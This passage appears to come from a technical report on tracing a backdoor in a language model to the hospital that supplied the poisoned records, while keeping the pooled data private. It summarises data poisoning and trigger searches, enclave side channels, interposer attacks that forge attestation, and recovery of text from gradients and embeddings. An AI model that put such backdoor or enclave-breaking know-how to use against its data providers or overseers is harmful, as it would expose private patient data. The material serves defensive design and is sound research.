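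Another remedy is clipping, in which the program shortens any gradient above a chosen length. In the digit experiment, however, most scores were close to zero, while a few outliers were several orders of magnitude larger. A low clipping limit makes the outliers look like many other records, while a high limit requires so much noise that it hides the other scores. Even with tight clipping, the estimated sensitivity was larger than the average score, so the noise would also exceed that average.

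Because the curvature depends on all the records, changing one hospital's record can change the scores of every other hospital's records, even if the program clips every record's gradient. The total privacy loss also grows with each score released. If each of a million scores has a privacy loss of ε = 0.5, simple addition gives a total of ε = 500,000, which offers no meaningful protection.

Shapley values have a similar weakness. Fu and colleagues changed one label in a small dataset of digits and recalculated the scores with five methods. With the most stable method, the largest change in a score was about equal to the average score. It was nearly five times the average with three other methods, and over 100 times the average with simple random sampling. These figures come from a single changed label, so the worst case could be higher.

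### Does training with noise help?

Some methods can avoid adding noise to the scores if the model was trained with differential privacy, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise at every training step. TracIn, one of these methods, uses versions of the model saved at many points in the training run. For each version, it multiplies a record's gradient by the query's gradient, then adds up the results. Because the saved versions are already private, a contributor can learn its own record's score without learning much about the other records.

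Fu and colleagues tested how this affects the ranking of records. They trained an image classifier with about 600,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, once with clipping alone and then with different amounts of noise. For each test image, they compared the 100 highest-scoring training images with and without noise. The second method in the table is a version of In-Run Data Shapley that also accounts for some curvature.

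| Privacy of training | ε | Overlap, TracIn | Overlap, In-Run Data Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 68 | 52% | 39% |
| Medium | 7 | 46% | 41% |
| Strong | 4 | 47% | 41% |

About half of the top 100 changed even with very weak privacy. Much stronger privacy changed hardly any more of them, which suggests that the rankings are sensitive to almost any noise in training.

The same scores were still useful for an easier task. The researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, then tried to find them by looking for images that strongly affected the model's predictions on those same images. Noise in training only slightly reduced the method's ability to find the mislabelled images. Differential privacy may therefore be compatible with finding mislabelled data, but lists of the records most responsible for a particular output are much less reliable.

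The protection covers a score that a record's owner receives, because the owner already knows the record. It doesn't extend to publishing the scores of all the training records, since the program needs each private record to calculate its score. Fu and colleagues know of no efficient way to protect a complete list.

### Adding noise to counts

Counts are much easier to protect. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used this to design a private alternative to KNN-Shapley. Their version uses all the records within a fixed distance of a test example, so each score depends on only three counts: the size of the dataset, the number of nearby records, and how many of those have the right label. One record can change each count by at most one, so a little noise is enough to protect them.

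At ε = 0.1, this method scored 0.82 to 0.93 at finding mislabelled records on three datasets, where chance would give 0.5. The original KNN-Shapley scored 0.49 to 0.50 once enough noise was added to protect it. The noise also reduced the success of the researchers' membership attack to roughly chance. Without noise, the new method leaked about as much as the old one, so replacing scores with functions of counts isn't enough by itself to protect the data.

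The same idea suits a trigger search. The following derivation applies standard results to the invented case, and nobody has tested it in a working system. Each contributor's enclave counts its records that contain the trigger. Adding or removing one record changes one count by at most one, so the program can add Laplace noise, a random number centred on zero, with a scale of

**largest change / ε = 1 / 0.5 = 2**

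The culprit's true count is 250. Noise of this scale exceeds 20 in either direction only about once in 22,000 draws, so it would almost never affect the result. If one patient might have ten records, protecting all ten together requires a scale of 20, which is still small compared with 250. The enclave can then release only the name with the highest noisy count, with no further loss of privacy.

Repeated queries use up the protection. Suppose the contributors allow a total of ε = 1 over the life of the pool, and the costs simply add up:

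| Queries allowed | ε for each | Noise scale | Effect on a signal of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | Negligible |
| 20 | 0.05 | 20 | The culprit still almost always comes first |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | The culprit comes first about half the time |

The last column assumes that nobody else's records contain the trigger. More careful accounting can allow somewhat more queries, but the number remains limited.

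This protection covers individual records but can't also hide the contributor. Removing a whole share could change a count by as much as 62,500, so hiding that change would require noise with a scale of 62,500/0.5 = 125,000. With that much noise, the culprit's 250 records would be too few to detect, and the answer would be little better than a guess.

No method can avoid this. At ε = 0.5, the probability that the enclave names a contributor when its data are present can be at most 1.65 times the probability when they are absent, plus δ. If the enclave names an absent contributor no more than 1% of the time, it can name a responsible one no more than 1.65% of the time, plus δ. The contributors can keep individual patients private, but they have to accept that the result may identify a contributor.

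### What influence sums would need

A contributor's total influence can have a similar bound, but only under stricter conditions. This too is a derivation, not a tested method:

1. Hold the model fixed. Multiply the query's gradient by an inverse curvature calculated only from public data, and scale the result to length 1.
2. Shorten every training gradient longer than *C* to length *C*. The limit must not depend on the private records either.
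3. Multiply each training gradient by the result of the first step. Every record's score now lies between −*C* and *C*.
4. Add up the scores for each contributor. One record can change one total by at most *C*.
5. Add Laplace noise with a scale of *C*/ε, or 2*C* at ε = 0.5.

If the average poisoned record scores 0.1*C*, the 250 records add 25*C* to the culprit's total, more than ten times the noise scale. The scatter of the clean records' scores, which already makes plain influence sums unreliable, may be a bigger problem than the privacy noise. If the scatter is 0.05*C* per record, it comes to about 12.5*C* for a whole share, so the privacy noise would add little to the method's existing error.

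The curvature in the first step has to come from public data because curvature from the sealed records would let one record affect every contributor's total. Fu and colleagues suggest using public data but leave open whether its curvature is similar enough, particularly for outliers. Poisoned records may well be outliers. The program could omit the curvature, with some loss of accuracy.

The guarantee is also limited because it treats the model as fixed. If a record had been absent from training, the final model would have been slightly different, and so would every gradient. The bound of *C* doesn't include this change, so it limits what the answer reveals to somebody who already has the model, but not what the model itself reveals. A complete guarantee would also require private training, which would add its own ε. A phrase search doesn't have this problem because it never uses the model's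 parameters.

### Rules for releasing answers

The safest arrangement is to approve a fixed question before training starts. For a backdoor, this could be a combined search for the trigger and the unwanted behaviour, run only if a test shows that the trigger works. This test would reject most searches for patients' names, but a model that had memorised a patient's record might also respond differently to the name, and so pass. The agreement should therefore list the types of fault that qualify, and somebody other than the person asking should approve each trigger.

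The query may need protection too. In a hospital, a prompt that exposed a fault could contain a patient's details. Fu and colleagues warn that scores can reveal information about the query to the owners of the training data. Investigators should use invented prompts where possible.

All the parties need to share one privacy budget, since they could combine their answers. If somebody repeats a question, the enclave should return the stored answer instead of drawing new noise. Otherwise, averaging 100 answers would reduce the noise to about a tenth. A slightly reworded question should count as a new one. A shared budget also lets a guilty contributor block an investigation by using up the queries on trivial faults, but reserving part of the budget for each party would prevent this.

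The operator should normally receive one name or "no clear answer". It doesn't need the poisoned records' ID numbers to repair the model, because an agreed program can remove the matching records and retrain inside the enclave.

An accused contributor needs more detail and can safely receive some of it. The enclave can give the contributor a list of its own records that contain the trigger, since whether a record matches depends only on that record. Influence scores for the same records would be riskier because they also depend on other contributors' data.

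An outside investigator could receive the sixteen noisy counts. These would show whether the accused contributor had 250 matches while the others had almost none, or only slightly more than a hospital that used the phrase innocently. If the enclave chose the name from the same noisy counts, releasing them too would use no more of the privacy budget.

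## What leaks while the answer is being computed?

An enclave that releases only one name may still reveal much more to the owner of the machine it runs on. The owner can't read the enclave's memory, but the owner's software supplies that memory, along with disk space and processor time. The owner may therefore see which memory pages and files the enclave uses, how long each step takes and how much data moves. Security researchers call these indirect leaks side channels. If a program opens 250 of contributor 7's records and hardly any from other contributors, the owner can guess the answer and may also learn which records led to it.

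### What the machine's owner can see

The disk is the easiest part to watch because it lies outside the enclave. *Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption doesn't hide the order in which a search reads the disk, and that this order can reveal exactly which records the search found. The paper cites an attack on encrypted search that recovered about 85% of queries starting from about ten known ones. Other attackers planted entries in the index so that every later query left a recognisable pattern. A contributor working with the machine's owner could do the same.

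Memory use inside the enclave is harder to observe, but *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, shows that a cloud operator can track it on Intel TDX using only software the operator controls. The attack finds which 4 KB pages a protected machine uses, then which 64-byte cache lines. The researchers tested it on two small language models, observing memory use as the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, looked up each word fragment in a table. The place where a lookup ended usually identified the fragment.

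The researchers recovered 500 one-sentence questions, each from a single trace. The recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, and they recovered more than half of the questions perfectly. For Llama, they first had to find the table's location in memory, which took about six hours. The accuracy figures assume that this step had succeeded.

An attribution program that tokenises sealed records inside an enclave could expose their text in the same way. At the speed of these tests, tracing all one million records in the invented case would take roughly a month on one processor core, but tracing a few thousand would take a couple of hours. Contributors can avoid the problem by tokenising their records before sealing them.

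Intel and AMD leave this kind of leak to programmers. Intel says in its security notice *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the enclave can prevent it by following Intel's guidance. AMD, in a notice also titled *TDXRay*, describes the techniques as known and outside what SEV-SNP is designed to prevent.

The connection to the GPU also leaks a little information. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined NVIDIA's confidential mode on an H100 and found that the driver encrypts the contents of its control commands but leaves most of their metadata readable. The machine's owner can therefore see when the driver issues these commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. Certain transfers also took noticeably longer at 4,096 bytes than at 256 or fewer, so their timing could reveal their size.

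The researchers don't report recovering anyone's data this way, but most of an attribution program's data would travel through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, which they couldn't inspect. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping and evening out the timing. Until those changes are made, an attribution program should send the GPU every record in batches of equal size. If it sent only suspicious records, the amount of GPU activity could show how many there were.

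### Which attribution methods are exposed?

A program leaks most when the data it finds determines what it reads next. Suppose each contributor's records are in a separate encrypted file. If the program looks up the trigger in an index and opens only the matching records, the machine's owner can see whose files they came from. A full scan reads all sixteen files whatever the trigger is, and still takes only seconds. To keep its timing steady, the program should add 1 to the count for each matching record and 0 for every other record, without running extra code after a match.

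Influence estimation already works much like a full scan, because it scores every record. It mainly leaks the records' lengths, since longer texts take more time to process. Padding all records to the same length would prevent this but waste some computation.

Retraining can leak too. When the enclave repeatedly halves the group of suspects, the owner can tell which half contains the culprit from the files the enclave reads each round. The four fixed splits avoid this because the enclave reads the same files in the same order whatever the results. The final check without the accused contributor would still identify that contributor if the enclave skipped their file. To prevent this, the enclave could read all sixteen files and give the accused contributor's records zero weight, as Abdullah X's replay system does with its dummies.

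### Oblivious algorithms

An algorithm is oblivious if its pattern of memory access depends only on public facts, such as the number of records. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to training on data pooled from several parties. It adapts several common learning methods, including neural networks and decision trees, so that someone watching an SGX enclave's memory accesses would learn nothing from them about the parties' records.

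Picking the highest-scoring records is a good example, because an ordinary sort moves data according to the scores. An oblivious sort uses a fixed sequence of comparisons. At each one, the program reads two records and writes both back, larger score first, even if they were already in order. The bitonic network, a standard design, needs this many comparisons for *n* records when *n* is a power of two:

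**n × log₂*n* × (log₂*n* + 1) / 4**

For 2²⁰ records, slightly more than the invented pool holds, that is about 110 million comparisons, which would take just over a second at ten nanoseconds each.

This also lets the enclave run a slower check on the matches from a phrase search without revealing how many matches each contributor has. The enclave sorts each share so that the matches come first, then checks the first 1,000 records from every contributor. The cancer hospital's 625 innocent matches would fit within that limit. If the check needs one forward pass per record, all 16,000 records would take about nine minutes on a B200.

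Searches that have to jump around in a large index need oblivious RAM (ORAM), which moves each item to a new random place whenever the program uses it, so that repeated visits to the same item look unrelated. Early work mostly hid accesses to storage outside the enclave, according to *TENNOR* (2026), a paper on running neural networks obliviously. "Double obliviousness" means hiding accesses inside the enclave as well.

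Onyx hides only disk accesses, whereas *O2N2* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is doubly oblivious. It arranges the data in many random trees. A query follows exactly one path down each tree and reads everything at the end of it, so every query does the same amount of work. Both systems look for the stored vectors (lists of numbers, such as fingerprints) closest to a query. The table gives their measured times for finding the ten nearest.

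| System | Vectors | Numbers in each | Share of nearest found | Time per query | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onyx | 20 million | About 3 KB of data | 90% | 12 ms | 64 GB index, 187.5 GB of disk |
| O2N2 | 1 million | 128 | 90% | 1.3 ms | 15 GB |
| O2N2 | 100 million | 128 | 90% | 3.5 ms | 2,325 GB |
| O2N2 | 8.8 million | 768 | At least 80% | 53.4 ms | 2,540 GB |

Onyx needed only one virtual processor, while O2N2 ran on a large TDX machine with 32 search threads and 3 TB of memory. On the million-vector test, a conventional search index adapted to be doubly oblivious took 161 ms, over a hundred times as long as O2N2.

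For the sixteen contributors, I would still use a full scan. It finds all 250 poisoned records if they contain the trigger, while a search of an oblivious index returns a fixed number of neighbours and misses some. Oblivious indexes make more sense for pretraining data or a service that answers queries all day. Hornetz and colleagues' oblivious tokeniser also adds little time in practice. Its lookups took 52 to 369 times as long as ordinary ones, but each still took only microseconds.

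A program's running time can still vary even if its memory access is oblivious. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026) describes a timing leak in an AI accelerator built into Intel processors. The accelerator switches parts of itself off to save power, and the resulting delays helped the researchers infer whether particular records were in a model's training data. Running the model on the GPU would avoid that accelerator, but not necessarily other timing leaks.

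### Physical attacks on memory

Several recent attacks break the enclave's protection itself. Most use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Researchers published two such attacks on older DDR4 memory in 2025. According to Intel (2025), the WireTap team matched encrypted values to predictable contents, and the Battering RAM team could read and change SGX-protected memory. Battering RAM also broke attestation on AMD's SEV. Its inventors told SecurityWeek that a rogue cloud employee or a data-centre technician could carry out the attack with only brief access to the machine.

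In October 2025, TEE.fail extended this work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The attack extracted cryptographic keys from TDX and SEV-SNP enclaves, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. With stolen attestation keys, the researchers could also run GPU work outside an enclave and still pass NVIDIA's attestation.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) is the newest interposer attack. It makes a protected machine read old data as if they were current, because the memory encryption on these processors doesn't check how recent the data are. On TDX, the researchers used it to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports.

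Two other attacks from 2026 need no extra hardware. *Mior* lets a malicious host read and change the memory of SEV-SNP machines and forge their attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers data from inside AMD processors, including the state of SEV-SNP machines.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | What the attacker gains | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX | Predictable data from encrypted memory | Physical |
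| Battering RAM | SGX, SEV-SNP | Readable SGX memory, broken SEV attestation | Brief physical access |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Secret keys, including attestation keys | Physical, plus control of the operating system |
| DDRop | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Stale memory contents, forged TDX attestation | Physical, plus control of the server |
| Mior | SEV-SNP | Readable and changeable memory, forged attestation | Control of the host software |
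| SKYFALL | SEV-SNP | Data from inside the processor | Privileged software |

The vendors don't promise protection against interposers. AMD's reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel stresses that the WireTap and Battering RAM teams assumed direct access to the hardware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that enclaves are supposed to guard against exactly this threat.

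Whether the objection matters to the contributors depends on who owns the machine. If the model's operator keeps the machine in its own building, the party the contributors are hiding their data from can open the case at any time. Renting from a large cloud provider with no interest in the result would make an interposer much harder to install, since the operator would need help from someone inside the provider. But it wouldn't rule out software attacks such as Mior.

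### The risk of waiting

An investigation needs records, checkpoints or an index kept for months or years after training, and the hardware may not stay secure that long. Researchers published TDXRay and all six attacks in the table in little more than a year. Contributors who keep data for three years should assume that somebody will break their type of enclave in that time.

How much data a successful attack exposes depends largely on where the keys are. An encrypted file stays unreadable if the machine storing it has no key. If a key service keeps every key in a running enclave, one successful attack on that enclave could expose all sixteen shares. Contributors would do better to keep their keys offline until an investigation begins. The main danger then is that a forged attestation could lead them to send the keys to an ordinary program. Before each key release, they should check for newly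 published attacks and refuse hardware with an unfixed flaw.

The machine's owner may have copied the files, so deleting them isn't enough to end the risk. The contributors can make every copy useless by destroying the keys, provided no one has already stolen the keys.

*SENTRA* (Zarezadeh, Eisoldt et al., 2026) splits training data into random-looking shares, as UTrace does, but stores the shares in several enclaves and can replace them with fresh ones. Its prototype ran 8.3% slower with hardware enclaves. An attacker would have to break into several machines, but if they all use the same processor model, one flaw could expose them all, so the parties should store the shares on different kinds of hardware.

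Checkpoints also carry some risk, because the difference between two of them reflects the records used to train the model in between. With a hundred checkpoints from one pass over the invented pool, each difference mixes the effects of 10,000 records. If the system saves a checkpoint after every batch of 32 records, as a complete Citadel-style history might, each difference reveals much more about individual records.

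### What a stolen gradient index could reveal

It may seem safer to delete the records and keep only their gradients, but a gradient can contain a surprisingly direct copy of its record. When one token passes through a layer, the gradient of that layer's weights is

**δxᵀ**

where *x* is the list of numbers entering the layer and *δ* is the gradient at its output. Every row of the result is a multiple of *x*. If *x* is (2, 0, 5) and *δ* is (0.1, −0.3), the rows are (0.2, 0, 0.5) and (−0.6, 0, −1.5), and both give away the proportions 2 : 0 : 5. In the first layer of many language models, those proportions identify the token.

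The gradient for a 500-token record is the sum of 500 such products. The words can still be recovered if the layer has 4,096 inputs, because the tokens' input vectors span at most 500 of the 4,096 dimensions. A thief can test each token in the vocabulary and keep those whose vectors lie in that span. Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) used this property in *DAGER* to recover whole batches of text exactly from language models' gradients.

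Compression makes this attack much harder. If a random projection reduces the 4,096 inputs to 32 dimensions, a 500-token record fills all of them, and every token in the vocabulary appears to fit. With 256 dimensions, short records could still be vulnerable, although LoRIF's further compression removes more detail. But the small LoRIF index holds about 40 KB per record, twenty times as much as the text. That is enough room to hold the text's information, so it would be unwise to rely on nobody finding a better attack.

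A thief may be able to identify records in the pool without reconstructing them. With the model and the projection matrices, the thief can compute the compressed gradient of a suspected record and look for the same numbers in the index. A match would show that the record was in the pool, and the index would probably also list who supplied it.

Each contributor's total reveals less, because it combines the gradients of 62,500 records. These totals could still reveal what kind of data a hospital supplied, and they support only the weaker form of influence estimation that sums over each contributor's whole share.

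### Can anyone reverse a fingerprint?

The CalTrain paper argues that nobody can turn its fingerprints back into the original images. This is plausible for exact copies, because the penultimate layer of a classifier discards many details that don't affect the class. But the privacy this gives is limited. In CalTrain's own test, a photo of A.J. Buckley led to other photos of him. A thief with the model and a photo of somebody could search a stolen database for that person in the same way.

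The claim that fingerprints can't be reversed is even weaker for text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Their method guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the original embedding, and uses the difference to improve the guess. A 500-token record is much harder to recover in full, and a language model's fingerprints differ from the embeddings they tested. Even so, contributors can't assume that a fingerprint is irreversible just because it is a list of numbers.

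The same kind of feedback helps a thief who already knows most of a record. Suppose only a patient's date of birth and diagnosis are missing, with 30,000 possible dates and 1,000 possible diagnoses. If a correct date brings the fingerprint measurably closer, the thief can find the date and the diagnosis separately in 31,000 guesses, which takes about 17 minutes at the speed of a B200.

An ordinary hash gives no such feedback, because a nearly correct record produces an unrelated result. The thief would have to try all 30 million combinations, but one processor core can hash roughly a million records of this size per second, so the search would take about half a minute. The contributors should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and store those numbers separately under their own keys.

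### What should the contributors keep?

The table compares the main choices for the invented case, assuming a thief gets the stored data and any keys needed to read them, but not the random numbers used in the hashes.

| What they keep | Approximate size | What a thief could learn | What an investigator could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the records and the base model | 16 GB | The full text | Use any of the three families of attribution |
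| A phrase-search index | 0.9 to 3.5 GB | The full text | Search for a trigger |
| A small LoRIF index | 40 GB | Whether a guessed record is present, and possibly some text | Estimate influence |
| Model fingerprints | 8 GB | Whether a guessed record is present, and possibly some text | Find similar records |
| Hashes with random numbers added | 34 MB | Almost nothing about the records' contents | Check a record that a contributor hands over |

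Keeping only an index greatly limits an investigation, and the gain in privacy is uncertain, or zero if the index supports phrase search. Hashes are much safer, but they can identify a culprit only if that contributor produces the incriminating records.

I would keep the records sealed until an agreed date, with their keys offline, and build any other index only when an investigation needs it. To stop a guilty contributor from withholding its key, the parties could split each key into sixteen pieces, any eleven of which would restore it. But eleven contributors acting together could then read everyone's data. After the agreed date, the parties would destroy the keys and keep only the hashes.

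## How can contributors check the run, and would cryptography do better?

Suppose the run in the enclave traces the backdoor to contributor 7, a hospital. The hospital can't read the other fifteen shares, and it may suspect that the operator's later changes caused the backdoor. Before accepting the result, it would want evidence of four things, and attestation at start-up covers only the first.

| What contributor 7 wants shown | Does start-up attestation cover it? | What else it needs |
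|---|---|---|
| The agreed code ran | Yes | Source code that contributors can read and rebuild to the same hash |
| The program read the same records as the training run | Usually not | A hash of each share, published before training |
| It examined the model that people actually use | No | Signed records that link training to the deployed model |
| Nobody discarded earlier results | No | A log outside the operator's control |

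Contributors can use a Merkle tree to commit to their records in advance. Each contributor hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root. To prove later that one record belonged to a share of 62,500 records, the contributor needs to reveal only 16 other hashes, or about 512 bytes. In *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), data sellers publish a hash of this kind on a website or blockchain, where any buyer or auditor can look it up.

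### Signed records for each step

VerifiableFL, a federated-learning system by Guo and colleagues, extends attestation from start-up to all of training. Every step produces a signed record with hashes of its input, code and output. Because one step's output is another's input, an auditor can follow the records from the datasets to the finished model. If a participant skipped the agreed data cleaning in one round, an auditor could tell from the records. The system slowed training by less than 10% for models such as BERT and GPT-2.

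In the invented case, the chain could have three steps:

1. **Training.** The input is the sixteen published roots, and the output is the finished model.
2. **Conversion.** The operator compresses the model for everyday use, which changes its hash.
3. **Attribution.** The input is the compressed model, the same sixteen roots and the trigger, and the output is the result.

If the operator gave the attribution program a different model, the hashes wouldn't match. If the operator had fine-tuned the model on its own data after the pooled training, the chain would contain an extra step. Contributor 7 could then ask an enclave to try the trigger on the versions before and after that step. The enclave would sign the result together with both models' hashes. An enclave can also sign statements about other properties of a model, such as its accuracy on an agreed test.

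The chain of attestations must also cover the service that people use. Guo and colleagues point out that nobody can verify claims about training through a model's public interface alone. The operator would therefore have to serve the model from an enclave that attests the hash of the model's weights. Otherwise, contributor 7 knows only that the program examined some model from the training run, which may not be the one being served.

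VerifiableFL runs its steps in what Guo and colleagues call exclaves, which guarantee that the code ran correctly but don't hide anything. The software holds no secrets, and the signing key stays in hardware that software can't read, so a side channel that exposes memory doesn't help an attacker forge signed records. This suits federated learning, where participants process their own data on their own machines. Data pooled on the operator's machine would still need an ordinary enclave to hide it, but that enclave could sign the same kind of record. Physical attacks that forge attestation would also defeat the signatures.

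### A log of every attempt

Even a correctly signed result can mislead if the operator picked it from many runs. Suppose a method uses random projections and names an innocent contributor in 5% of runs. An operator that runs it twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one false accusation, which it could publish with a valid attestation.

A log can prevent this if the enclave starts only after the log contains an entry for the run. The entry would include hashes of the code, the model and the query, and the enclave would add a hash of the result afterwards. An entry with no result would show that the run crashed or was stopped. Several contributors should keep copies of the log, because the operator controls the enclave's disk and could restore an older version to erase earlier attempts. The log can also track the shared privacy budget.

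The operator shouldn't choose the random seed either. If the program calculated the seed from the query, the operator could reword the query until it produced a convenient seed. Instead, each contributor could send the enclave a secret random number once the query is in the log, and the enclave could combine all sixteen numbers into the seed. One honest contributor is then enough to make the seed unpredictable.

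### Would a second run give the same answer?

A contributor might prefer to check the run by repeating it, but even an honest repeat can give slightly different results, because the GPU may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In bf16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. GPUs usually add numbers in a more precise format, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

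How closely a repeat run should match the original depends on the method. A phrase search returns whole-number counts, so a repeat should match exactly, and any difference is suspicious. Influence scores may differ in their last digits, so the parties should agree beforehand how much difference to accept. They could set this limit by running the program several times on public data. If two contributors' scores differ by less than the limit, the program should return "no clear answer".

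A hostile host has also been able to make correct, attested code produce less accurate results without reading or changing the enclave's memory. Processors have settings that control the rounding and precision of floating-point calculations, and security researchers found that some SGX enclaves accepted whatever settings the host had left in place. The attribution program should set these controls itself and begin with a short calculation whose answer everyone knows.

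### Proofs of attribution

Repeating a large attribution may take more computing power than a hospital has. For such cases, Karchmer and colleagues designed a protocol in which a powerful prover calculates the scores and a weaker verifier checks them. The scores should predict how the model would behave if it were trained on a random part of the data. For each prediction, the verifier adds the scores of the records in that part and subtracts the scores of the rest.

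A verifier can train a few models on random parts of the data and measure the average squared error of the scores' predictions, but it doesn't know how small that error could have been. An error of 0.22 might be the best possible, or another set of scores might achieve 0.022. A prover that pays contributors according to their scores could halve every score to save money, and the larger error might still look acceptable.

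A fixed limit on the error could also reject a correct answer. Suppose the model's behaviour counts as +1 if the backdoor works and −1 if it doesn't, and contributors 3 and 12 each supplied enough poison to create it. If each contributor is included half the time, the best scores are 0.5 for each of the two (plus a constant). Even these have an error of 0.25, because the effects of the two contributors don't simply add up. The protocol therefore checks how far the scores are from the best possible ones:

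**error of the reported scores − lowest possible error ≤ ε**

(This ε is a limit on accuracy and has nothing to do with the one in differential privacy.) The check works as follows:

1. The verifier sends the prover a list of random parts of the data, with a random seed for each. It secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The prover trains a model on every part and returns the models along with its scores.
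3. The verifier retrains the marked models itself. If any of them doesn't match, it rejects the scores.
4. If they all match, the verifier uses the prover's models to estimate both errors, and accepts the scores if the difference is small enough.

The verifier can estimate the lowest error any list of scores could achieve, without finding the best scores, by comparing models trained on overlapping parts of the data. If records' effects simply add up, the similarity between two models' behaviour falls in proportion to the drop in overlap. Any faster fall comes from interactions between records, which no list of scores can capture.

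If both parties follow the protocol, the verifier ends up with nearly optimal scores with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the prover cheats, even with unlimited computing power, the verifier accepts scores that miss the limit with a probability of at most δ. The number of models the verifier has to train grows in proportion to

**log(1/δ)/ε²**

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 460 models, ignoring constant factors. The prover has to train about 4,600 models for the check, plus whatever it needed to calculate the scores.

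These numbers don't depend on how many records there are, which is very useful for scoring a million records separately but not for scoring sixteen contributors. Leaving out each contributor in turn takes only 80 training runs, so contributor 7 could repeat the whole attribution with less computation than the check requires.

The guarantee also limits only the overall error, so the ranking can still be wrong. Suppose one contributor causes a mild fault and deserves a score of 0.3, while everyone else deserves zero. If the prover moves *t* of that score to an innocent contributor, the error rises by 2*t*². With ε = 0.1, *t* can be as high as 0.22, which would give the innocent contributor 0.22 and the culprit only 0.08. Lowering ε to 0.01 would prevent this reversal, but the verifier would have to train about 46,000 models.

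If the records are sealed, the verifier also needs its own enclave, because it trains on the contributors' data. It could at least use a processor from a different manufacturer, so that one hardware flaw wouldn't undermine both the attribution and the check. Karchmer and colleagues also fix the random seeds, and the verifier needs a way to recognise equivalent models despite rounding differences.

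### Computing on secret shares

Contributors who don't want to trust a chip manufacturer can split their data into random-looking shares and use secure multi-party computation (MPC), as UTrace does. With arithmetic modulo 100, a contributor might split 7 into 93 and 14. Neither share alone reveals anything about the 7, but together they make 107, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 100. To add two hidden numbers, each server adds its own shares. Multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages, and comparisons require more, so network traffic is often a bottleneck.

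*Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2022) uses MPC for influence estimation. Before buying another party's dataset, a model's owner wants to know how much it would improve the model. The owner calculates the query gradient and the inverse curvature from its own data without MPC, then encrypts their product. Only the gradient of the other party's data and the final multiplication need MPC. Together they take about as much private computation as one training pass.

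The datasets for sale were small, with 440 images or 30 patient records each, and the model was logistic regression. On the patient records, the estimated ranking of datasets correlated with the ranking from retraining at 0.81 to 0.88. Xu and colleagues' shortcut wouldn't work directly for the sixteen contributors, because the curvature depends on all their shares and nobody holds all of them unencrypted. The protocol also assumes that both parties follow the rules, though they may try to learn what they can.

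Peng and colleagues use a stronger form of MPC that detects cheating. Their system lets a buyer and several sellers calculate how useful the sellers' data would be for the buyer's task without revealing the data. Each hidden value *x* has a tag equal to α*x*, where α is a secret number that no party knows in full. If a party adds an error *e* to the value, it can't change the tag to match. The final check gives −α*e* instead of zero, and the calculation stops.

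This catches a party that interferes with the calculation, but not one that supplies different data from the start. Peng and colleagues therefore hash the hidden data inside MPC and compare the result with the hash the seller published earlier. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, this took 529 seconds for 128 KB. At that rate, hashing the hypothetical pool's 2 GB would take about three months, whereas an enclave could do it in seconds.

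Sampling makes the check much faster. If a seller has changed 1% of its data blocks, hashing 458 random blocks detects the change 99% of the time. In the invented case, a culprit might replace only its 250 poisoned records, or 0.4% of its share. Checking 458 records would then detect the replacement only 84% of the time, and detecting it 99% of the time would require checking about 1,150.

Peng and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for three sellers. With 65,536 records of ten numbers each, this took 3.4 hours for a nearest-neighbour classifier, 7.6 hours for a small neural network and nearly 35 hours for a decision tree. The underlying protocol has four parties and assumes most of them are honest.

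Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, applied cheating-resistant MPC to a transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use. They argue against enclaves because the hardware is expensive, users must trust its manufacturer, and researchers keep finding new side-channel and physical attacks. Their method replaces training with a straight-line approximation of its effect on the model, somewhat like influence estimation.

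The test used only the last attention layer of ViT-Tiny, a small image model, to save time. Calculating the change for one batch of images took 8,572 seconds, or about 2.4 hours, on a single processor thread. Without MPC, the same method valued datasets of 10,000 images in about 200 seconds. The MPC version also sent 6,674 GB over a simulated 10-gigabit network. Two hospitals with a 1-gigabit connection would need almost 15 hours for the transfer alone.

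SecDVA also requires trust. A third party, the dealer, prepares random numbers for the other two, and it must follow the protocol and not collude with anyone. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest using a data-trading company or a large cloud provider as the dealer. A contributor that trusts a cloud provider this far might be willing to let it run an enclave.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on hidden data was correct without revealing the data. *ZK-VALUE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check payments in a data market. In its example, a group of hospitals sells patient data through an operator. If the operator quietly moved 5% of the money from a small rural hospital to a large one, neither the rural hospital nor a regulator could prove it without seeing everyone's records.

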